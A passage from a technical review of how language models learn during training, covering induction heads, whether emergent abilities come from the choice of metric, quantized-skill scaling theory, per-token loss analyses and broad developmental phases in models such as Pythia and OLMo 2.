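| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying | Nearly a smooth exponential fall |
| The previous-token head and matching | Smooth exponential fall |

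They concluded that the circuit has two heads, but the model must learn three parts: passing on the previous token, matching, and copying. Adding more labels delayed the drop by making copying slower to learn, although many researchers had assumed that copying was easy. Adding more characters also delayed the drop, by making matching slower to learn.

Barez and colleagues summarize this study differently, saying that many heads develop gradually and that the sharp change comes from adding up their effects. The heads' effects do add up in the finished network. But the sharp change doesn't require many heads, because when Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, the loss still dropped suddenly, though later.

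An experiment by Olsson and colleagues provides similar evidence in language models. They altered the architecture so that a head's key at each position could include the key of the previous token, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary for matching. One-layer models then developed the large gain from context that they normally lack, and in two-layer models it came earlier than usual. The toy problem would lead us to expect this if one of the parts were built in.

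In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that learning to copy the previous token can be abrupt on its own. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable for a given amount of training data. With ordinary attention, one solution attends evenly to the whole sequence and a competing one attends to the previous token. In one of their settings, the most probable pattern jumps from the first to the second at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, a simplified version whose weights need not sum to one, the pattern sharpens gradually. Networks trained in the usual way matched both calculations.

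This jump is between models trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't directly explain a jump within one training run. Lavie and colleagues inferred that copying begins without any advance signal. That is in some tension with the early rise in the participation ratio that Xu found in Pythia 1B, although Xu measured an induction head and the theory covers only the previous-token step.

Aoyama and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of what models do before induction. Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained models on random sequences of a few symbols. The models first gave every symbol equal probability, then based their predictions on how often each symbol had appeared in the context, and finally on which symbols had followed the current one. Bietti and colleagues (2023) found that induction heads emerge after the model has learned which tokens generally follow which.

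These theories make it plausible that induction heads form abruptly in a model of any size, but they give no reason to think that only induction heads do. The toy problem doesn't involve repetition or text, and any skill that depends on several parts working together should also stall and then improve quickly. If induction is special, it must be because of how often a model can use it.

### How much repetition the heads need

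Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition. Aoyama and colleagues found that stretches of 1,024 tokens with no repeated pair are very rare, if they exist at all. More than 95% of stretches of 16 tokens or fewer have no repeated pair, and models trained with contexts that short never formed induction heads.

To find out how much repetition is enough, they defined two quantities. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context. *Reliability* is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence k q b t m r k q m r, the last four tokens have all appeared already, so the frequency is 4 out of 10. The second k is again followed by q, and the second m by r, but the other two are not followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 2 out of 4.

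Aoyama and colleagues then trained 60 small models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. The models had two layers, 50 million parameters and a context of 64 tokens. A program generated their training text based on how often each token follows another in English web pages, and imposed the chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence.

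Induction heads formed in some of the models and not in others, with a clear boundary between the two groups. The team fitted a formula to the highest prefix-matching score in each model, where *f* is the frequency, *r* is the reliability and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} \approx \sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472 \ln f + 1.251 \ln r + 2.322)\big)$$

The coefficient for reliability is 2.65 times the one for frequency. Setting the score to one half gives the boundary:

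$$r = 0.156\, f^{-0.378}$$

This requires a reliability of about 0.20 if half of all tokens have appeared before, 0.37 if one in ten has, and 0.89 if one in a hundred has.

The number of repeated pairs therefore does not determine whether induction heads form. With a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, about 9% of tokens begin a repeated pair. Swapping the two values gives the same 9%, but heads formed only with the higher reliability. With the lower reliability, a model that predicted repetition would be wrong nine times out of ten, as with "Mrs Potter" in the *Harry Potter* paragraph.

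The exact numbers probably do not carry over to natural text. Aoyama and colleagues used the context lengths at which heads began to form in real English to guess that the thresholds there are a frequency of 0.1 to 0.2 and a reliability of 0.1 to 0.15. At those frequencies, the fitted boundary would require a reliability of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Natural text must have something the artificial text lacked that helps the heads form.

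Aoyama and colleagues also experimented with text generated from nine artificial languages. Their results suggest that whether induction heads form may also depend on other properties of the text. When the next token did not depend on the current one, no heads formed according to the prefix-matching measure, even with a frequency and a reliability of 0.9. Near the boundary, with one value at 0.1 and the other at 0.3, heads formed in only one of the nine languages. Like English, that language had a few very common words and many rare ones, and its words fell into groups whose members behaved alike.

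The case for persistence at scale is that repetition in the training text does not depend on the model. A model with 13 billion parameters trains on the same kind of text as a small one, usually in longer sequences, which contain more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues also found that model size did not help predict when induction heads form.

The benefit does not seem to shrink in larger models either, since the gain from context after the change is about 0.4 nats at every size. Olsson and colleagues found that large models predict better throughout a text, but most of their advantage over small models already exists by the tenth token. The part of the loss that induction plausibly affects is therefore about as large in a 13-billion-parameter model as in a two-layer one, so it is reasonable to expect a visible bump in both.

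### Abilities that look sudden because of the scoring

Induction would be more unusual if other abilities that seem sudden turned out not to be. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examines "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent in small models and present in large ones. It argues that many of them seem sudden because of the way researchers score the answers.

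Consider a sum with a five-digit answer that counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. Steady progress on single digits therefore looks like an ability that is missing at first and then arrives quickly. For a model with *N* parameters and an answer of *L* tokens, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote this as

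$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^L, \qquad p(N) = \exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big)$$

where *p* is the probability of getting one token right, *c* is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. They acknowledged that this is not true, but the curves it gives resemble the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using multiplication and addition problems on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on longer answers jumped as model size increased, but scoring the same answers by the number of wrong tokens showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, which tests with fewer questions had been too coarse to detect.

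Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules, multiple-choice grading and exact matching of the answer. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

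This objection does not apply to the induction change, because the loss, the in-context learning score and the prefix-matching score are all continuous. A small improvement in the model produces a small change in each of them. If most other reported jumps come from the scoring and this one does not, induction looks exceptional.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later analysis that gives the argument some further support. Across several thousand models from a public leaderboard, none of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. But each benchmark mixes many questions and skills, and the models came from many developers, so the comparison could easily hide an abrupt change in one skill during one training run.

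### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Changing the scoring does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports an early counterexample, from saved checkpoints tested on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability the model gave to the correct answer all began to improve only when the training loss had fallen below a certain level. The result shows that improvement has a definite starting point, but not that it is fast once it starts.

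*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained on addition with different random seeds, testing them on sums of lengths they had not seen in training. It uses a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong. The models still fell into two clusters, which suggests that all-or-nothing scoring did not create the gap between success and failure. The comparison is between runs, so it does not show how quickly any one model improved.

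*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) is more directly relevant because it tracks models during training. Several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time, so one badly chosen metric is unlikely to explain the result. The models were small, so the finding doesn't show whether similar jumps occur in models with billions of parameters.

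In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They pointed to sharp changes within single training runs, in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and in the models' internal representations. Schaeffer and colleagues were explaining jumps between models of different sizes, which can be artefacts of scoring even if individual models change abruptly as they train.

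### Why one visible bump does not rule out others

The view that induction is a special case therefore best explains why we can see the circuit form. The circuit's parts depend on each other, so it forms quickly, and it helps predict so many tokens that the average loss curve bends when it does. We can't infer from either fact how many other circuits form just as quickly but help on far fewer tokens.

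Barez and colleagues argue that most transitions are too small to appear as a bump in the loss, so a smooth curve is not evidence that none occurred. The calculation about addition leads to the same conclusion. A model could learn to add as abruptly as it learned induction, and the resulting drop of 0.00002 nats would not be visible in its loss curve.

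## The view that many sudden changes are hidden in a smooth loss curve

If one abrupt change can be too small to show in the loss curve, a smooth curve could hide thousands of them. Training may consist mostly of such changes, with the formation of induction heads only the largest. Neel Nanda and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that phase changes may be everywhere in training. A theory of scaling laws from the same year explains how they could add up to a smooth curve.

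### How discrete skills add up to a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, treated a language model's knowledge as a collection of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. They called these skills "quanta". In their theory, a model either has a skill or lacks it, with nothing in between, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the *k*th skill helps to predict a share of tokens equal to

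$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α + 1) is the number that makes all the shares sum to one. In the simplest version, each token depends on exactly one skill. The loss on that token is *b* until the model learns the skill and *a* afterwards. Once the model has learned the first *n* skills, its average loss is

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

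The sum is the share of tokens whose skill is still missing. Replacing it with an integral gives the expression on the right, which is a power law in *n*. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the loss also falls as a power law in model size, as it does in practice.

By the same arithmetic as for addition, a skill that saves one nat on one token in a thousand lowers the average loss by 0.001 nats. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 from the losses of the Pythia models. With that value, and a saving of one nat per token for every skill, the formula gives these steps:

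| Skill, in order of use | Share of tokens that need it | Fall in the average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8% | 0.08 |
| 10th | 0.65% | 0.0065 |
| 57th | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1,000th | 0.0045% | 0.000045 |

During the induction change, the gain from context grew by about 0.25 nats, or 250 times the step from the 57th skill. The comparison is rough because the gain is a difference in loss between two token positions rather than an average loss. But most tokens in the 2022 study's 8,192-token contexts come after the 500th, so the effect on the average should be similar. Induction would then have to lower the loss by about three nats per token on 8% of tokens, which is plausible for repeated names and phrases.

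The theory also explains why the only visible bump comes early. Michaud and colleagues suggested that the time needed to learn a skill may be inversely proportional to how often the model can use it. The second skill would then take about twice as long as the first, while the 101st would arrive only 1% later than the 100th. Later steps are smaller than early ones and closer together relative to elapsed training time.

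According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory can accurately predict how fast the loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) still uses the theory's basic idea to explain how an all-or-nothing difference in what two architectures can compute might produce a smooth improvement in loss.

### Toy problems with a smooth average

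To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 tasks at once. In each task, the network receives 100 random bits and must learn to predict whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even, without being told which three. The tasks appeared in the training data with power-law frequencies.

The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task. The average loss across tasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. This shows that learning in discrete steps can produce a smooth curve, although the team had built the theory's assumptions into the data.

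Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging across tasks blurs sudden drops in loss. With 64 similar tasks, the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median fall on a single task.

They also dropped the assumption that skills are independent. In their version, the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/*p*, where *p* is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. In one experiment, each of 32 tasks had its own part and a part shared by all of them. The loss on one task fell partway when the network learned the task's own part, levelled off, and then fell sharply when the network learned the shared part. An induction head likewise depends on a previous-token head, so this version suits language models better than one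 that treats skills as independent.

### Following individual tokens

The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of fully trained Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss drops at one model size, but more typically it improves at several. They called the first kind of token "monogenic" and the rest "polygenic", by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many.

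These comparisons are between models of different sizes, not stages of training. Each size was trained only once, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed tokens within a training run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on each token of a fixed validation set at successive checkpoints. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to each token's loss:

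$$\ell(t) \approx \ell_{\text{post}} + \Delta\,\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda(t-\tau))\big]$$

Here ℓ<sub>post</sub> is the loss after the drop, Δ is the size of the drop, τ is the time of its midpoint and λ is its steepness. The fitted drops had similar shapes but happened at very different times. Many tokens improved early and progressively fewer did later, roughly following a power law. When Wang and colleagues replaced every token's drop with the same average shape and kept only the times, they still reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve.

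The drops in loss on individual tokens also came in a plausible order. Loss tended to fall first on tokens in books, papers and general web text, and last on tokens in code. It fell later on tokens that require a long context than on those the model can predict from a few preceding words. In examples from three independent runs, loss on the same token fell at about the same time, which would be surprising if the drops were noise.

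This is the best evidence for the view from a model of more than a billion parameters, but it is better evidence about when tokens improve than about how suddenly. The middle 80% of a sigmoid's drop takes about 4.4/λ, so a sigmoid with a small λ describes a slow decline. Wang and colleagues presented the sigmoid as a convenient summary and did not claim that learning follows it exactly. The fitted curves average out to the real loss curve, but this is uninformative because any set of reasonably good fits would do the same.

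They also report results for models of up to about 6 billion parameters, but they plot these results against model size, as in the Pythia comparison, so the results can't show a sudden change during training.

### Splitting the loss on a single token

If predicting one token takes several skills, its loss could be smooth for the same reason the overall loss is. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore divided each token's loss into parts. Their method, POLCA, treats training as movement through a space with one dimension for each parameter and calculates how much of a token's improvement comes from movement in each of several directions. For a token *x*, a direction *v* and the parameters θ at two successive checkpoints, the main term is

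$$\langle v, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \;\langle v, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is how steeply the loss on *x* changes in that direction, and the second is how far training moved the parameters in that direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss surface curves strongly and added a correction for the curvature. Adding up these changes in loss over training gives each token a separate curve for each direction. An algorithm then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

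They first tried this on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require a carry. In 358 + 267, for example, 8 and 7 make 15, so the model has to write 5 and carry 1. When the team grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, they could tell which digit of the answer each token was, but not whether it needed a carry. Only 51% of tokens in the best cluster needed one, compared with 97% in the best POLCA cluster.

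"Hidden breakthroughs", which occur after the average loss has levelled off, appeared in 35.5% of POLCA's clusters and in none of the ordinary loss curves.

The same method produced meaningful clusters in a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions the team kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. The clusters' ordinary losses stayed smooth while their losses in particular directions changed suddenly.

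The carrying result is impressive because the researchers did not tell the algorithm about carries. The count of breakthroughs is less convincing. Kangaslahti and colleagues dated a breakthrough to the moment when a curve's slope changes most, but even a curve that bends gently has such a moment. The 35.5% figure therefore measures how many clusters changed late, and we have to look at the individual curves to judge how suddenly they changed.

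A sudden improvement in one direction also does not necessarily make the model suddenly better at anything, because movement in other directions can cancel it out. In the Wikipedia model, the curves of two clusters mirrored each other, one falling as the other rose. POLCA may be detecting real reorganisations inside the model, but these differ from the induction change, after which the model predicted repeated text much better.

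Applying POLCA to a large model would take a lot of compute and storage, because it requires frequent checkpoints and calculations of the loss surface's curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested it only on small models.

### Circuits that change in several phases

Researchers can also look for hidden changes in the attention heads themselves. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) does this with a problem that copying can't solve. A two-layer transformer sees four items, each followed by its label, and has to label a fifth. Each of three tasks assigns labels to items differently, so the model has to infer the task from the examples.

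With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three jumps, and the attention patterns changed each time:

- At 30–40% accuracy, the model ignored the examples and relied on labels it had memorised for the fifth item. With three tasks, this is right about a third of the time.
- At about 75%, it also used the labels in the examples, but not which item each label belonged to.
- At 100%, the first layer combined each item with its label, and the second layer used these pairs to identify the task.

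Minegishi and colleagues used a simpler version, with two tasks and a different label for every item, to explain why labels help even without their items. The model has memorised two possible labels for the fifth item, one from each task. If one of them appears in the examples, it must belong to another item, so the other label is correct. With *K* items, this happens with probability 4/(*K* − 1), and otherwise the model guesses between the two labels. For eight items, the expected accuracy is 79%. Models restricted to this strategy matched the theory almost exactly.

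The team then gave each layer two heads. Accuracy rose much more smoothly, because one head could keep using memorised labels while the other developed the more advanced circuit. The second head's attention pattern still shifted markedly at around step 30,000, passing through the same intermediate circuit, so the fairly smooth accuracy curve hid a change of mechanism.

The 13-billion-parameter model of 2022 has 1,600 heads, so there are far more ways for one head's progress to hide another's in the loss curve. We don't know whether this happens. Minegishi and colleagues found similar attention patterns in GPT2-XL, with earlier layers combining the examples and later ones attending to the labels, but they examined only the finished model, not how these patterns developed during training.

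### What developmental interpretability expects

Researchers in developmental interpretability try to understand a model by finding the stages in which its internal structure forms. They expect some transitions between stages to be hard to see in the loss curve, so they look for them with other measurements.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how much the parameters can vary without increasing the loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε<sup>λ</sup>. A low λ means that many changes to the parameters are harmless.

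They estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and divided training into five stages, with a boundary wherever λ briefly stopped changing. The model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer common phrases, and then formed previous-token heads and induction heads in separate stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that the main changes in the fifth stage remain undetermined. Runs with other random seeds gave similar divisions.

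The induction circuit formed over two stages, even in a tiny model. This supports the idea that some of the structure of training is not visible in the loss curve. But Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief pauses between them. Large models could therefore still develop in stages, as developmental interpretability claims, even if most of the changes are slow.

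Work on larger models hasn't settled whether their smooth loss curves hide many sudden changes. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how the attention heads of Pythia-14M respond to small changes in how often a given token follows a given context. They found 510 groups of tokens with similar responses, including sentence openings and exponents in mathematical formulas. The groups remained coherent in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Large models thus seem to share much of the small model's structure, but these were all finished models, so the results don't show whether that structure formed suddenly.

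### Why smoothness can't decide

One model could learn a thousand skills abruptly, at evenly spaced moments, with each skill lowering its average loss by 0.001 nats, while another model improves steadily by one nat over the same period. Their loss curves would never differ by more than about 0.001 nats, so ordinary measurement noise would make them indistinguishable. A smooth curve is therefore not evidence for or against hidden steps.

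Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They acknowledged that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation of the smooth loss curve than many invisible steps.

The distinction between monogenic and polygenic tokens makes the problem worse. Under the theory, a token whose loss drops suddenly depends on one skill (monogenic), and a token whose loss falls gradually depends on many (polygenic). Unless researchers can identify the skills in some other way, no token's loss curve can count against the theory.

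Researchers' choice of tasks is also biased towards those with right answers that a network either can or can't work out, such as parities, carries and label assignments. Much of language doesn't require such a jump. For example, a model can gradually improve its estimate of how often "very" precedes "good".

Defenders can reply that the smooth curve is only compatible with sudden changes, and that the evidence for them comes from more detailed measurements. Induction shows that language models trained on ordinary text do learn some things abruptly, and nothing in the usual explanation for this is specific to induction. It would be a strange coincidence if the only circuit to form abruptly were also the one useful enough to produce a visible bend in the loss curve.

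That is a good reason to expect more than one sudden change, but it does not show that sudden changes account for most of what a large model learns.

### Predictions that could tell the views apart

If each skill has its own frequency in the training data and its own time of being learned, making one skill more common should make the model learn it earlier without making the drop in loss larger. Wang and colleagues found something like this with artificial arithmetic problems. When they trained on more problems of one kind, the model learned more of its test examples earlier, while the steepest part of each drop stayed about the same. Changing the training data is a better test than fitting curves to a finished run, although more examples could also make gradual learning start earlier.

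Skills should also arrive in a similar order in different models if the training data are similar. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 91 simple tasks on models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a task that combined two simpler ones no earlier than either of them. But the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, and a consistent order is just as compatible with gradual learning.

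Counting the sudden changes late in training would be more revealing. With α = 0.083, the theory of Michaud and colleagues implies that ten times as much training yields about 8.4 times as many skills. There should then be far more sudden changes between 10 and 100 billion tokens than between 1 and 10 billion, and each should affect fewer tokens. If induction is a special case, a search of the later period should find few sudden changes or none. If large models instead pass through a few broad phases, many skills should change at around the same points in training.

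Researchers could also average the loss over only the tokens that seem to need the same skill, then remove any that don't belong. If the model learned the skill in one step, the drop in average loss should get steeper as they remove those tokens, until only the spacing of the measurements limits how steep it can look. If the model learned the skill gradually, the drop would stop getting steeper well before that.

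Recording the loss on a fixed set of tokens every few hundred training steps would be enough for either test and would take little storage at any model size.

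## The view that large models pass through a few broad phases

A third possibility is that large models pass through a few stages, always in the same order, with each one fading into the next over billions of tokens. Induction heads would then form quickly within a long early stage, in which a model stops relying on general word statistics and learns to use the preceding text. Some of the evidence for this view comes from models with 32 billion parameters, well above the size at which anyone has measured the induction change directly.

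### From word frequency to longer sequences

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares language models with much simpler predictors. The simplest scores each word by its overall frequency in the training data, whatever comes before it. An *n*-gram predictor also uses the previous *n* − 1 words. For example, a 5-gram predictor looks up how often a word followed the preceding four words in the training data. If it never did, the predictor uses only the preceding three words and multiplies the result by 0.4, and it repeats this step with fewer words as needed.

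The team examined 1,418 checkpoints covering three architectures, including ten sizes of Pythia from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they recorded the probability the model assigned to one word in each of about 78,000 sentences absent from the training data. They then calculated how closely these log probabilities matched those of each simple predictor.

In every model, the match between predictions and word frequency peaked early. The longer the word sequence, the later its match peaked, up to five words, the longest length tested. As predictions moved towards the longer sequences, they moved away from the shorter ones, and they moved further away in larger models.

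These predictors overlap, because a common word is also common after many particular phrases. To separate them, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a weighted sum at each checkpoint:

$$\ln p_{\text{model}} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln p_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \ln p_{\text{5-gram}} + \beta_s\, s$$

Here *s* measures how close the word is in meaning to the words before it. The weights changed in three phases. First, the weight on frequency climbed from about zero to a peak, while the weight on five-word sequences stayed flat or dipped slightly. Then the weight on frequency fell and the weight on five-word sequences rose sharply. Finally, both changed more slowly and began to settle.

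At the peak of the frequency weight, the three predictors explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. This close fit is unsurprising, because a table of word frequencies closely approximates a model that has learned little else. The fit then worsened, most in the largest models, but stayed at or above 50%. The largest models also began to outperform smaller ones on standard tests during the last phase, so much of what makes a large model useful is probably in the variation that these predictors don't explain.

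### The same phases without attention

Mamba and RWKV are language-model architectures that keep a running summary of the text instead of using standard attention. Michaelov and colleagues trained six small models of each kind, along with six Pythia-style transformers, on the same text in the same order. All three architectures went through the same *n*-gram phases. From step 80 onwards, the models' log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures.

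The *n*-gram phases therefore can't depend on attention-based induction heads, so finding these phases in a transformer with 12 billion parameters is not evidence that its induction heads formed abruptly, or at all. The Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 and 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens, so larger ones might behave differently later in training.

Michaelov and colleagues suggested that the task of predicting the next word may produce the phases, whatever the architecture. They did not track induction heads, but they cited earlier findings that these heads form only after a model has learned the *n*-grams in its training data. That would place induction some time after the frequency peak.

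### How a model's internal vectors spread out and contract

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked for phases in models' internal representations. They studied OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They ran thousands of texts through each checkpoint, took the final layer's vector at the last token of each text, and measured how these vectors varied across texts.

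One measure, RankMe, estimates how many directions the vectors vary in. It is the exponential of the entropy of the directions' shares of the variance. Two directions with equal variance give a RankMe of 2, but if one has 90% of the variance, the result is 1.4. Xu applied the same formula to single heads, but called the result a "participation ratio", a name that usually refers to a different formula.

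The other measure, α<sub>ReQ</sub>, is how quickly the variance falls from the strongest direction to the weaker ones. The variance in the *i*th direction is roughly proportional to *i*<sup>−α</sup>. With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the strongest direction's variance, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. When the vectors spread into more directions, RankMe rises and α<sub>ReQ</sub> falls.

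Li and colleagues found three phases while the loss fell almost continuously:

- In the "warmup" phase, the vectors collapsed into a few directions. This happened while the learning rate was still increasing.
- In the "entropy-seeking" phase, they spread out again, and the effective number of directions grew two- to threefold.
- In the "compression-seeking" phase, the variance became concentrated in the strongest directions and the effective number fell.

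The later phases coincided with changes in Pythia's abilities. During the expansion, the models' answers to trivia questions increasingly agreed with a predictor that looks up the longest matching piece of text in the training data, and this agreement peaked towards the end of the phase. Accuracy on the trivia questions then rose steeply, mostly during the contraction, whereas accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved throughout both phases. The rise on trivia may look steeper than the change in the model because only complete answers count towards accuracy.

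The weak directions still matter despite the contraction. Pythia 1B answered 84% of the science questions correctly. Its score fell to 23%, about what guessing among four options would give, when only its ten strongest directions were kept, but was 85% when only those ten were removed.

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a linear model with no attention. It reproduced all three phases if some tokens were more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. When the team removed either condition, the contraction disappeared. The common tokens separated from each other first, and the vectors then spread out as the model's predictions for common tokens became more confident. The rare tokens separated last, when no unused directions remained, so the model had to place them along existing ones. Each direction grew in proportion to its current size,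 so the strongest grew fastest.

The toy model shows that the sequence of phases can occur without induction. Language models meet both conditions but are far from linear, so we can't conclude from the toy model that the same mechanism operates in them.

Li and colleagues marked the phases on graphs but did not give token counts for the boundaries. In their example from the warmup phase, OLMo 2 7B still produced repetitive text that ignored its context after 1,000 steps, or 4.2 billion tokens. If its learning rate increased for 2,000 steps, as in OLMo 2 32B, the collapse lasted until roughly 8.4 billion tokens. The expansion and contraction would then take up the rest of the run, which totaled about 4 trillion tokens.

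If OLMo 2 7B formed its induction heads in the same window as the 2022 models, they formed while its final vectors were collapsing. A model might repeat itself because it has learned only common phrases or because it has just begun to copy, so OLMo 2 7B's repetitive text does not show whether its induction heads had formed by then.

### Does every model contract?

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) extended the search for phases to OLMo 2 32B. They estimated how much a model's vectors reveal about the input tokens and how much about the tokens that come next. A model that compresses well keeps only the information about the input that helps with prediction.

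The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models first gained information about upcoming tokens and then slowly discarded information about the input. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the second phase began as the loss started to level off. Conklin and colleagues concluded that most of pretraining is slow compression. These results are good evidence that a broad, gradual phase exists in models well above 13 billion parameters.

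OLMo 2 1B went through the expansion too, but then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from good compression. Li and colleagues, however, had reported all three of their phases in the same model and in even smaller Pythia models. The findings don't strictly conflict, because one team measured the spread of vectors in the last layer and the other measured information averaged over all layers. Still, if the same model contracts by one measure and not by the other, contraction is hard to treat as a stage that every model passes through.

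The number of phases is uncertain too. Li and colleagues noted that OLMo 2 7B may expand and contract again later in training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports three phases in how GPT-2 models learn word forms: a start-up phase before 100 million tokens, rapid learning up to 10 billion, and a plateau. In OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, the first two phases merge into one, most likely because the public checkpoints begin well after 100 million tokens, too late to separate them.

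### From word pieces to grammar

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) examines what the vectors represent, which measures of spread and information don't show. It uses a crosscoder, a separate network that describes a model's internal vectors as combinations of features, such as "plural noun", from a shared list. Training one crosscoder on several checkpoints together made it possible to follow the same feature through training.

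They then estimated how much each feature helped three models with about a billion parameters each choose the right verb form, as in "the dogs bark", and compared its effect across checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, many of the useful features after 1 billion training tokens responded to specific pieces of words, such as the ending "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion tokens, the model had more general features, including one for plural nouns that refer to people. A feature for prepositions had almost all of its effect at the final checkpoint, at 286 billion tokens.

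Pythia 1B's accuracy on these verbs rose from about 50% to over 90% between 0.13 and 4 billion tokens and changed little afterwards. Its features kept changing for the rest of training, so a model can reorganise internally for a long time while its accuracy stays flat. According to Xu, the model already had a strong induction head at 2.1 billion tokens, while it was still learning grammar rapidly. The two changes overlap, but this does not show that either one caused the other.

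Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints because accuracy or internal activity shifted around them. Their results can therefore describe what changed between those checkpoints, but they are not independent evidence that the checkpoints mark stage boundaries. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to study when features form and finds that most begin to form around one point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. This fits a few broad phases better than a steady stream of unrelated skills, which should start at many different times.

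### The implicit curriculum hypothesis

Liu and colleagues used 91 simple tasks to test their "implicit curriculum hypothesis", which holds that models acquire skills in a stable order, that different models share this order, and that a combined skill comes no earlier than its parts. They tested ten models from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families. The two LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal, were trained on very different mixtures of text and code.

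For each model, the team ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy reached 80%. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.64, for OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 410M, to 0.93, for OLMo 2 7B and 13B. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87 despite their different training data.

Copying strings such as "gTpigTHK" and working out what simple pronouns refer to came first. Changing the case of letters came next, then forming plurals and the "-ing" forms of verbs, then translation, and finally harder problems such as multi-step arithmetic. If induction heads form early, that would explain why copying came first, but the checkpoints were too far apart to test this, since the whole induction window fell between the start of training and the first useful measurement.

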